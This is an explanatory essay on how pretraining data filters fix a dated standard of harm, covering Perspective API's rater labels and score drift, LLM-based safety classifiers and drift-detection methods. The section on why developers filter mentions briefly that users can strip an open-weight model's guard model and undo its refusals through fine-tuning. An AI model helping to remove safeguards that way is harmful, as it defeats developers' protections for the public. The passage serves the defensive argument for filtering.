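# Filtering pretraining data by today's standards of harm when those standards change

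## What it means to fix a standard of harm during pretraining

A large language model is a program that produces text. It acquires most of its abilities from a corpus, a very large body of writing that developers gather mainly from the web. Before training, developers usually remove some of this writing, including spam, duplicates, and text that a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, has scored as harmful or offensive. The classifier reflects what the people who labelled its examples or wrote its instructions considered harmful at the time. Such judgements change over the years and differ between countries, but a model trained on the filtered corpus does not change with them. Researchers have raised this concern since 2021, though developers have strong safety reasons to filter.

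### From corpus to finished system

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a passage and predicts how it continues. A training algorithm then compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. After many repetitions, the weights hold grammar, facts, styles and attitudes. The model retains anything it learns from a document as small changes to these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

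Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, which takes much less computing, developers show the model examples of good answers and then reward the outputs that human raters or automated graders prefer. They then build the model into a product with other software, often including a guard model (a classifier that checks users' messages and the model's replies). After release, they keep the system current through further fine-tuning (more training on smaller sets of examples) and access to outside databases, without repeating pretraining.

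A harm standard is the line that a group, regulator or classifier draws between acceptable and unacceptable content, and developers can apply one at each of these stages. In post-training, raters follow instructions about what counts as a bad answer. A guard model applies its own standard, which a company can change without changing the main model's weights. The pretraining filter, the rule or classifier that determines which documents developers remove before pretraining, comes first, so the later stages can only work on a model that the filtered corpus has already shaped.

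Filtering is also the hardest of these controls to see from outside. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can complain, and a journalist can try the same request on a rival product. When a developer removes a document from a corpus, users see no refusal that they could report or test. Developers also tell the public little about their filtering. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted their filtering methods into eight kinds, from lists of banned words to human review. Most of the reports came without the scripts others would need to repeat the filtering, and the recent ones tended to describe it in general terms. The report on Google's Gemma models, for instance, gave its purpose as "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances" and mentioned heuristics and classifiers without further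 detail. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a separate category for "blackbox" filtering, in which a company applies an internal policy or sends text to an outside scoring service.

### One memoir, followed through

Suppose a woman publishes a memoir online about growing up gay in a small town in the 1970s, and quotes the word that other children shouted at her. A crawler copies the page into a corpus. What happens to the page then depends on the developer. The open multilingual model Apertus is a good example because its developers disclosed their method.

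*Apertus* (2025) describes a filter in which an existing language model converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and a small neural network turns the vector into a toxicity score. The developers trained that network on texts labelled for bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion and ability, and for violence and abuse. For each language, they set a threshold at the score that only the top 5% of documents in that language exceed. They counted documents above the threshold as harmful and removed them.

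Whether the memoir stays in the corpus therefore depends on the classifier and the other documents as well as its own words. The classifier may not recognize that the author quotes the slur to describe what it did to her. Because the filter removes a fixed share of documents, a book with the same harm score could be kept in a language whose web pages mostly score higher and removed in one whose pages score lower. Leaving one book out of training entirely will make no measurable difference to a model, but a classifier that gives this memoir a high score will tend to score similar memoirs highly too, so the filter will disproportionately remove this kind of writing.

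How often such a filter flags text that its own developers would call harmless depends on where they set the threshold. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) deliberately set a cautious one, treating documents that scored 3 or more as harmful, which covered 4.7% of the deduplicated corpus. When a sample was annotated again, 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3 received a lower score, which made them harmless by the project's own standard. The project kept flagged text and attached written reflections to it, so a false alarm did little more than add an unnecessary comment, whereas a pipeline that deletes flagged text would have lost the document.

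The memoir also illustrates two different objections to a text: that it is harmful and that it is offensive. Harm sets back someone's interests, such as their safety or livelihood, while offence affronts feelings or convention and may not set back anyone's interests. Filters mix the two. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions of toxic language that range from profanity and sexually explicit content to threats and incitement to violence. A single toxicity score, such as the one the widely used Perspective API returns, does not show which of these a document contains.

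### The argument in five premises

The case for treating all this as a risk can be set out as follows.

1. A pretraining filter encodes the judgements of particular people at a particular time.
2. Removing the text that the filter marks changes what the model learns.
3. Judgements of harm and offence change over time and differ between cultures.
4. Developers cannot cheaply bring the weights into line with a changed judgement.
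5. A model out of step with better or later standards wrongs some of the people it affects, or hinders the change of standards itself.

Conclusion: filtering of this kind has a cost, which developers should weigh against its safety benefit.

Someone can accept this conclusion and still filter heavily because they judge the benefit to be larger than the drawback. But the drawback is significant only if every premise holds. If removing abusive text barely changes a model, or if a short round of post-training can make up for the loss, the drawback is small however fast public judgement changes.

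The premise about "better or later" standards combines two different things, since a society's standards can also get worse. A model that held to the older ones would then do some good. Developers replace their models often, which weakens the premise about cost, but only if they also revise the filter. If they run the old classifier over the new corpus, the new model inherits the old standard.

### The first statements of the worry

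The idea entered the literature on language models when *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned of "value-lock". Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that social movements work partly by changing how people talk, and that technology built on a language model risks fixing older, less inclusive language in place. Their main example was Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote or updated articles on earlier incidents. A model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from before that work would have learned the older framing. They doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models fully often enough to keep up. They thought fine-tuning might help, provided someone found suitable text and a way to test the result.

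Bender and colleagues also criticised the filter used to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large public collection of web text. The filter removed every page containing any of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Most of the words concerned sex, and some, such as "twink", are common in online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves. Such a list may well keep out pornography, but it also keeps out writing in which people reclaim a slur or describe themselves positively.

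Later that year Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, gave the worry the name that has stuck, "value lock-in", meaning that values held at one time become hard to change later. Their example was "queer", long widely considered a slur but since reclaimed as a name people use for themselves. They wrote that developers must keep updating a model with broader and newer data unless they mean it to represent one community at one time. Their evidence was indirect. Earlier research had shown that models predict text less well when it dates from outside the period of their training data, and that new data corrects this but making the model larger does not. That research did not show whether any model has slowed a change in anyone's values, and Weidinger and colleagues wrote that lock-in "may" impede social movements.

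Both papers identified the age of the corpus as the main problem. A filter adds a second date, that of the standard it applies. The corpus contains writing and disputes from many decades, and the filter applies one recent standard to all of it. Bender and colleagues held that unfiltered web text over-represents racist and misogynist views, so a filter that removes abuse may bring a model closer to present standards than the raw corpus would. But the same filter can also remove accounts by dissenters and victims from which a later standard might have developed.

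### Why developers filter all the same

The strongest reason for filtering pretraining data is that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user" (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off its guard model and undo its trained refusals with a little fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models pretrained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched after pretraining, with no loss on unrelated tasks. They do not call filtering a complete defence, since a user can still give the model the missing information at the time of use.

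For some material, the possibility that standards will change gives developers almost no reason to hold back from filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers share filters for child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols, on the grounds that no developer gains from having such content in a corpus.

People disagree more about the harm of slurs, sex and insults, and the evidence that filtering them out has a lasting safety benefit is also thinner. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from the studies so far that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards into a model, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. So the argument for filtering is strongest where people agree most about harm. Where they disagree, developers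 would need a reason other than durability, such as sparing ordinary users abusive output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists as difficulties that content moderation has cultural biases and that whether a text is harmful depends on context.

### A current example: Beam

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters (weights), pretrained in just under four weeks on 23.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Its single paragraph on safety filtering reports that automated filters removed or redacted unneeded personal data and removed "not safe for work" content. The paragraph names no classifier or threshold and does not give the share of text removed. "Not safe for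 work" comes from office etiquette and covers what a person would not want a colleague to see on their screen, so it is closer to a standard of offence than to one of harm.

Reflection AI describes its quality filtering in far more detail than its safety filtering. The company cut its English web text from about 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion by removing duplicates and then applying rules and classifiers. It also tested a widely used set of filtering rules at the usual thresholds and found that they would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen to keep. It tried its quality classifier on well-written documents about taboo subjects, a category that might include the memoir. The paragraph on safety filtering describes no comparable check.

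For post-training, Reflection AI instead wrote a safety policy and gave it to a model, which produced sample answers with their reasoning. An automated judge discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The company removed the policy text from the remaining examples and used them to train Beam's safety teacher, a separate model whose behaviour it later merged into Beam. In the company's own tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If Reflection AI wants to change a clause of the policy, it can rewrite the clause, generate new examples and repeat that stage. To change what it counted as not safe for work, it would have to recover the discarded pages and train on them. The copies of Beam that people have already downloaded would stay the same.

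## How a classifier turns people's judgements into a definition of harm

Reflection AI does not disclose in its report who decided what counted as "not safe for work", but someone must have. According to Premise 1, a filter encodes the judgements of the people who make such decisions. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help the moderators of comment sections.

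*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in another 61. Lucy Vasserman, who leads engineering at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*). Jigsaw originally built it for "people talking to each other".

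### The definition and the instructions

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". This definition sets two conditions, one for the comment's manner and one for its effect. Hartmann and colleagues found that the rules for the people who labelled the training examples required only one of them, so a rater could mark a comment as toxic either because it was rude or because it might drive someone away.

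The difference matters for the memoir about growing up gay in the 1970s. The memoir quotes a slur, which is rude, but few readers would abandon the book over it, so the passage passes under the public definition and may fail under the scheme. A calm account of a beating is civil, but it could fail because some readers will stop reading. Raters may not all have worked from the same wording. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* quotes labels from Jigsaw's public datasets that combine the two conditions, defining a "very toxic" comment as a hateful, aggressive or disrespectful one "that is very likely to make you leave a discussion". Jigsaw did not document its annotation process fully enough for outsiders to tell which wording a given score is based on.

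The condition about effect is also a doubtful description of how people behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so some of those posts had been holding readers' attention. The condition also doesn't fit a web page or a novel, which has no discussion for anyone to leave.

Even careful instructions leave some cases for each rater to decide. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), whose raters followed instructions meant to match Perspective's scores, lists cases the raters found ambiguous. They did not know whether text was toxic if it reported neutrally on war or crime, was satirical, or quoted toxic words to disagree with them. Some reclaimed slurs are acceptable only from members of the group concerned, and the raters could not see who had written the text. Someone still had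 to choose a label in each case, and the label does not show that the case was ambiguous.

### Raters, and the merging of their answers

Perspective grew out of a project with the Wikimedia Foundation, and the project's published method shows how a crowd's opinions become training data. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to find personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. At least ten people then labelled each of about 116,000 comments. Raters first had to score at least 70% on a test whose answers the researchers had set. Such a test can exclude people who disagree with the researchers as well as careless ones, though here it removed only about 2% of raters.

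The raters' agreement was still modest, at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Wulczyn and colleagues remarked that "there is no single true class" for such comments, and they compared two ways of merging the ten answers. They labelled each comment either with the majority's verdict or with the proportion of raters who called it an attack, such as 0.7 for seven out of ten. Classifiers trained on the proportions did better, even at predicting the majority's verdict.

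Perspective also used proportions. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten people rated each training comment, and if six of ten called it toxic, its label was 0.6. Such a label shows how much the raters disagreed but not who disagreed. Suppose six of ten raters mark a passage from the memoir as toxic, and the other four are the only gay people in the group. The label is 0.6, as it would be if the four had been anyone else.

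In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues gave the same 25,500 news comments to three groups of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and neither. Five people from each group rated every comment. The average differences between groups were small and went in both directions, so swapping one group for another would not have made the labels uniformly stricter. But the groups' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the two identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages matched. The choice of raters therefore matters most for text about those identities. Hartmann and colleagues found no published record of who Perspective's raters were.

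### From a score to a deletion

The classifier learns from the merged labels to predict scores for text the raters haven't seen, and it can pick up patterns they didn't intend. An early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because "gay" had appeared so often in abuse. Jigsaw published the fault and added harmless examples to correct it. The classifier also judged each text without the surrounding conversation or any information about the speaker. It read only the first 501 characters, so a developer who submitted the whole memoir would have received a score for its opening lines.

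The chance that a text with a Perspective score of 0.9 is toxic depends on how common toxic text is in the collection. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary text. If 0.9 is a correct probability on that set, the evidence in the text favours toxicity by nine to one. In a collection where one comment in a hundred is toxic, roughly the rate of attacks that Wulczyn and colleagues found on Wikipedia, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 11, or a chance of about 8%. When Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 Americans to rate social media comments for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half agreed with Perspective where its score gave a 90% likelihood of toxicity.

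Someone must then choose the threshold. The makers of one comment platform set it at 0.8 by default, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as a common choice in research, a well-known test set uses 0.5, and a Microsoft team that tuned the threshold for web pages settled on 0.4. A passage that scores 0.6 is toxic under the last two thresholds and acceptable under the first two. The consequences of exceeding the threshold also differ. On the comment platform, a writer whose comment exceeded it could rewrite the comment, and if the new version also scored too high, a human moderator decided. Writers have no such chance when a pretraining filter deletes their text for reaching the threshold.

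### The same prompts, scored twice

*RealToxicityPrompts* is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, which researchers give to language models to see whether they continue them in a toxic way. Its creators scored the openings with Perspective in 2020 or earlier. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored them with Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), using the same threshold of 0.5. About 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. They report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic openings, though their counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give 46%. Scores for whole sentences changed even more, with only 5,228 remaining in the top quarter of the scale, where the collection had originally had 25,000.

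This is instrument drift, a change in a classifier's scores that comes from an update to the classifier. The texts and the threshold were the same both times, but Jigsaw updated the system. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a new model trained partly on about 4.6 billion messages, mostly from online forums. If Jigsaw also collected new labels, some of the shift could reflect a real change in what raters found toxic. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from each cause, because Jigsaw published neither the labels nor a full list of updates.

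A second test makes a change in public judgement a less likely explanation, because public opinion rarely moves as far in six months as the scores did. HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about that long, ranked 37 language models partly by how often Perspective scored their output as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored outputs, 13 models received a different result and 24 changed rank. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th place to 23rd.

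Two developers who filtered with the same service at the same threshold, one in 2020 and one in 2023, could therefore have kept different texts even though neither had chosen a different standard. The difference would be much smaller in an ordinary corpus than in *RealToxicityPrompts*, which was built to include far more high-scoring text than the web contains.

### When the filter also grades the model

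Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers often used Perspective for testing as well as filtering. Researchers filtered corpora with it, trained new classifiers on its scores, and then used it to grade the results. This makes the filter's mistakes matter more, because a test that relies on the same classifier may not expose them.

Suppose Perspective gives the memoir a high score because of the quoted slur, and the developer removes it along with most writing like it. The trained model will seldom write that way, so Perspective gives its output low toxicity scores, which the developer takes as evidence that the filter worked. A model that had learned from such memoirs and could write frankly about the same childhood might score worse. People who read both models' answers could notice what the first one lacks, but the toxicity score would not show it. Hartmann and colleagues have not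 measured how much error this circularity adds. They also warn that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors may be no better.

It will soon be impossible to repeat these checks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score new text. The standard will remain in use through Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, which was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions and so reflects many of the same raters' judgements.

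### Filters that follow written instructions

Newer filters replace most of the crowd with a language model that follows a written prompt. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for scoring a text from 0 (safe for everyone, including children) to 5 (highly unsafe), and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, apply them to a sample of web pages. They used 10,000 annotated examples to train a lightweight classifier. They attribute these labels to GPT-4 in one place and to experts in another, so it is unclear how far people checked them. The training data also included 3,000 comments that Jigsaw's raters had labelled toxic years earlier. Maini and colleagues used a further 600,000 scored samples to adjust the filter's thresholds.

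A second language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, scored pages directly from the written instructions. Perspective's developers had averaged people's ratings when they disagreed, but Maini and colleagues gave each page the higher of the two scores because they wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible. They rewrote much of the flagged text with added context instead of discarding it.

A written prompt has the advantage that anyone can read the standard and argue with it. In this one, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs or "controversial topics" is enough for a score of 2. The worked example, a sentence proposing to overthrow the government because its members are corrupt, scores 4 as extremist and illegal. The prompt doesn't distinguish between governments, so a pamphlet from the American Revolution or a post by a dissident under a dictatorship could receive the same score. It includes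 an instruction to consider context and tone, but no rule for a victim quoting a slur.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes HarmFormer, a classifier that sorts pages into safe, toxic and "topical". Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it, such as news reports or advice on recovering from addiction. HarmFormer classifies each page separately for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. In a sample of one million pages from FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text, 10.6% were topical and 3.9% toxic, so a filter that confused the two could remove far more topical pages than toxic ones.

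To build HarmFormer, two of Microsoft's in-house experts first labelled 491 web pages. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77, and they discussed their disagreements to refine the guidelines. Mendu and colleagues then adjusted a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni until its labels matched the experts' well. They ran the prompt on three million pages and trained HarmFormer on about 253,000 of the pages GPT-4 Omni had labelled.

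HarmFormer scored 0.85 out of 1 for finding toxic pages on F1, a measure that combines how many it finds with how many it flags wrongly. The test labels came from the same GPT-4 Omni prompt as its training labels, so the score mainly measures how well it copied that model. On a separate set of short texts published by OpenAI, it scored 0.73, compared with Perspective's 0.66. It was weakest on hate and violence, where many false alarms were pages that only reported a hateful incident, which the topical category was meant to protect. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories leave out offences specific to one culture, such as a page recommending head massages, which may offend people who consider the head sacred.

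### Where the snapshot goes

A snapshot is a harm standard as it stood when people gave the labels or wrote the instructions. A developer can edit a written prompt more easily than recruit a new crowd to label text, but the standard also depends on which model applies the prompt. Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt with several models. It scored 0.83 against the experts' labels with GPT-4 Omni, 0.64 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash, 0.35 with Gemma 2 and 0.06 with a version of DeepSeek's R1. They had expected the other models to score lower because they had tuned the wording for GPT-4 Omni.

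Maini and colleagues had the same difficulty with small Llama models, which often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. One model gave a 4 to a student's article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and possible exposure to radiation, apparently because of a joke about the sun.

More capable models may not make that mistake, but they also have tendencies that are not in the instructions. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave two recent Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the question and definitions that human raters had received for a large set of news comments. The majority of raters had called 7.6% of the comments toxic. Haiku flagged 22%, and Sonnet flagged 27% of a smaller sample. Much of the error came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments that did not contain it and 51% of those that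 used it four or more times, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed its answer when "they" replaced "you". All seven models they tested had the same bias.

The result shows that people and a model can apply different standards when given the same definition. It does not show how often such a filter would err on whole web pages, because the study covered comments. Part of the model's standard comes from its training on other people's text and ratings, and nobody wrote that part down. Premise 1 therefore holds for the newer filters too, although it is harder to identify whose judgement they encode. A developer who wants to record the standard has to keep the exact version of the judging model as well as the prompt.

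### Do people agree about the clear cases?

One possible objection is that the choice of raters matters mostly for borderline text. Almost everyone recognises a direct threat or a pornographic page, so it hardly matters who rates them. If that is right, premise 1 is true but makes little difference for a large part of what developers filter.

Some evidence supports the reply. Kumar and colleagues found that at least one of five raters differed from the rest on 85% of comments, but they had deliberately chosen many comments from the range where people disagree most. In an earlier trial, agreement was 80 to 90% at the two ends of Perspective's scale and about 65% in parts of the middle. Raters can also agree more on narrow categories than on broad ones. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four people labelled 158 passages from Punjabi songs. Their agreement was measured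 with Fleiss' kappa, which like alpha runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.84 for profanity and 0.65 for toxicity in general, but only 0.64 for violence. HarmFormer's results also fit the reply, with an F1 of 0.91 for sexual content and 0.51 for hate and violence.

In the study by Goyal and colleagues, groups of raters differed by at least a point on about 12% of comments for toxicity, but on only 0.4 to 0.5% for threats. Part of the gap comes from the scales, which had four points for toxicity and three for threats, but most of it probably comes from threats being rare. Rarity can hide disagreement about what counts as a threat. If two raters each mark 1% of comments as threats and never choose the same ones, they still give the same answer to 98% of comments.

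Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each flag 1% of items, but never the same ones, agree on 98% of them. Chance alone would give 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%, so their kappa is slightly below zero. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelled tweets in several languages and agreed more than 97% of the time on scams and adult content, but scams were so rare that the corrected figure for them was noticeably lower. Kappa was 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral.

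Goyal and colleagues compared the odds that each group would apply a label and found that the groups differed most over threats. The odds that the comparison group would call a comment a threat were 0.71 times those of the African American group and 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ group. For toxicity, the ratios were 0.99 and 0.96. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that even when all five raters called a comment toxic, they chose the same reasons for it only 0.4% of the time. One comment labelled a threat told government officials to go and jump off the Brooklyn Bridge, which others might have called an insult.

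So people may well agree about an explicit promise to kill someone while disagreeing about where the category ends, which is where a filter has to set its boundary. Perspective's threat scores also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the old prompts. They shifted more than the scores for any other attribute compared, and about twice as much as those for profanity. The studies of agreement between raters compare people who rated text at around the same time, so even perfect agreement would not show that raters twenty years later would choose the same labels.

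## What it means for a standard to drift, and how drift is detected

Raters twenty years from now might label today's texts differently because words have gained new meanings, a rule has changed, or people judge the same words differently. Premise 3, that judgements of harm and offence change over time, is mainly about the last of these. Researchers who study spam filters and other long-running classifiers have definitions that help to separate these changes and methods for detecting them.

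### Real and virtual drift

Let *x* stand for a text and *y* for its right label, harmful or harmless, under the standard of the day. The joint probability P(x,y) describes how often each text turns up with each label, and it splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines concept drift as any change over time in the joint probability of a text x and its label y. This is the product of P(x), how often the text occurs, and P(y|x), the probability that the label is right for that text. If only P(x) changes, the drift is virtual, meaning that some texts become more or less common but each keeps its old label. If P(y|x) changes, the drift is real, and the boundary between harmful and harmless text moves. Often both change at once.

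P(y|x) can fall between 0 and 1. It is about 0.6 for the memoir passage that six of ten raters called toxic. If two of those six later change their minds, it falls to about 0.4, and the majority verdict flips to non-toxic even though the other eight raters haven't changed theirs.

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) gives two examples of real drift in a newspaper's comment section: a new hate speech regulation and a manager's decision to restrict fewer comments. The paper considers virtual drift more likely, because the language and targets of abuse keep changing. But rules do change, and *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) tracked this by collecting the rules of Reddit communities every week or two. It found that many edits changed only punctuation or capital letters, while a few added rules that would change moderators' decisions.

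Norm drift is the part of real drift in which people understand a text as they did before but judge it differently. Real drift can also occur because a word's meaning changes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which used to mean ham and has become a political insult. This is real drift because the right label for "what a gammon" has changed while the text has stayed the same. It isn't norm drift, because nobody had to change their view of insults.

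Drift also differs in timing. A new slur that spreads within weeks of a news event produces sudden drift. A reclaimed word such as "queer" produces gradual drift, which *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes as a period when examples come from both the old and new distributions, with different probabilities. Some people still hear an insult while others use the word for themselves, so the label depends on whom the developer asks. An oath such as "damn" loses its force a little at a time, which Lu and colleagues would call incremental drift. Drift can also recur, as when an insult for a foreign people loses its force after a war and regains it in the next one. A developer who had discarded the wartime standard would then have to collect it again.

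### Why the removal rate can hide a change

Suppose a filter removes 50,000 documents from a corpus of 1,000,000, and its decisions exactly match the standard of the day. Some years later, people apply a new standard to the original corpus. They also remove 50,000 documents, but only 40,000 of these were removed the first time.

| | Later standard removes | Later standard keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
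| Filter removed | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Filter kept | 10,000 | 940,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Judged by the later standard, the earlier filter wrongly removed 10,000 documents, a fifth of all its removals, and wrongly kept another 10,000. Yet the removal rate is 5% under both standards.

Watching the classifier's scores would not help either. The classifier scores the text alone, so it gives the same texts the same scores even when public opinion has changed. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) states that methods that work without labels look for changes in the incoming data, so they cannot detect concept drift when the data stay the same. A filter like the one used for Apertus removes the top 5% of documents in each language, so its removal rate would stay the same even if the scores changed.

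A change in scores is weak evidence that the standard has moved. Scores may also change because the text covers a new topic or because the classifier was updated, as when Perspective gave different scores to the same prompts. Some detectors try to find real drift without labels by monitoring the classifier's output or confidence, but *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) warns that these tend to raise false alarms because noise looks much like change.

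The developer therefore needs people to relabel some of the documents. In a random sample of 1,000, about 20 labels would change. Sampling the removed and kept documents separately is more efficient. Raters would want to keep about 100 of 500 removed documents but remove only about five of 500 kept ones, so estimating the rate of wrongly kept documents well takes many more labels. A developer who has deleted the removed documents can't sample them to see which writing the filter wrongly took out.

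### Two detectors

With a steady supply of fresh labels, a program can check for drift. *Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, describes a widely used method, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). DDM tracks a learning system's error rate, which should fall or level off as examples accumulate if the task stays the same. A clear rise suggests that the task has changed.

After each new label, DDM updates the share of mistakes so far, *p*ᵢ, where *i* is the number of labels. It also computes the standard deviation of that share:

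*s*ᵢ = √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *i*)

DDM stores *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest, as *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ. When *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ, it issues a warning and begins to save examples. When the sum reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ, it declares drift and trains a new model on the examples saved since the warning. If the error falls back before then, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

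If a filter disagrees with its raters on 2% of the first 1,000 documents, the standard deviation of its error rate is about 0.44 percentage points. DDM then warns when the error rate plus its standard deviation reaches 2.89% and declares drift at 3.33%. If the standard then changes so that the filter is wrong on 4% of new documents, and the mistakes arrive evenly, the warning comes after roughly 300 more labels and the declaration after roughly 900. The new model would learn from the roughly 600 examples labeled in between. If 5% of them are harmful, that is only about 30 examples, which is very few for learning what people now consider harmful.

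Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets in which they knew when the rule changed. On one, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. It made little difference for a perceptron, the simplest of their three kinds of model, and the perceptron did slightly worse with it on three of the eight datasets. On real prices from an Australian electricity market, a decision tree with drift detection had an error rate of 10.4% for the last day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. The method correctly raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time.

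DDM tracks only the total number of mistakes. If people came to accept some documents they used to object to, and the filter had been removing half of them and keeping the other half, the removals would become mistakes and the decisions to keep would become correct, so the total might hardly change. Lu and colleagues describe a later method, Linear Four Rates, that tracks the rates of correct and mistaken decisions separately for each class.

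*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results, for instance a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct decision. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at each possible point and compares their averages. If the averages at some split differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, ADWIN drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

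Suppose the window holds 2,000 results, with a mistake rate of 2% in the first half and 4% in the second. If the window is cut in the middle, the two parts differ by two percentage points. If it is cut after 500 or 1,500 results, one part mixes results from before and after the change, and the difference is only about 1.3 points. The difference is largest where the change happened, so the developer doesn't have to guess in advance how fast the standard will move. Whether two points are enough for an alarm depends on the size of the two parts and the rate of false alarms the developer will accept.

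### Updating the classifier and updating the model

The best response to an alarm depends on the kind of drift. The simplest is to train a new model on recent examples. The developer has to choose how far back to go, since a short window reflects current standards closely but leaves little to learn from. The developer can also keep the old examples and give them less weight as they age. If standards recur, it helps to keep several models and change how much each one's vote counts, so that an old one can be used again. If only one region of the data has changed, such as the treatment of a single word, it may be enough to adjust the part of the model that handles it.

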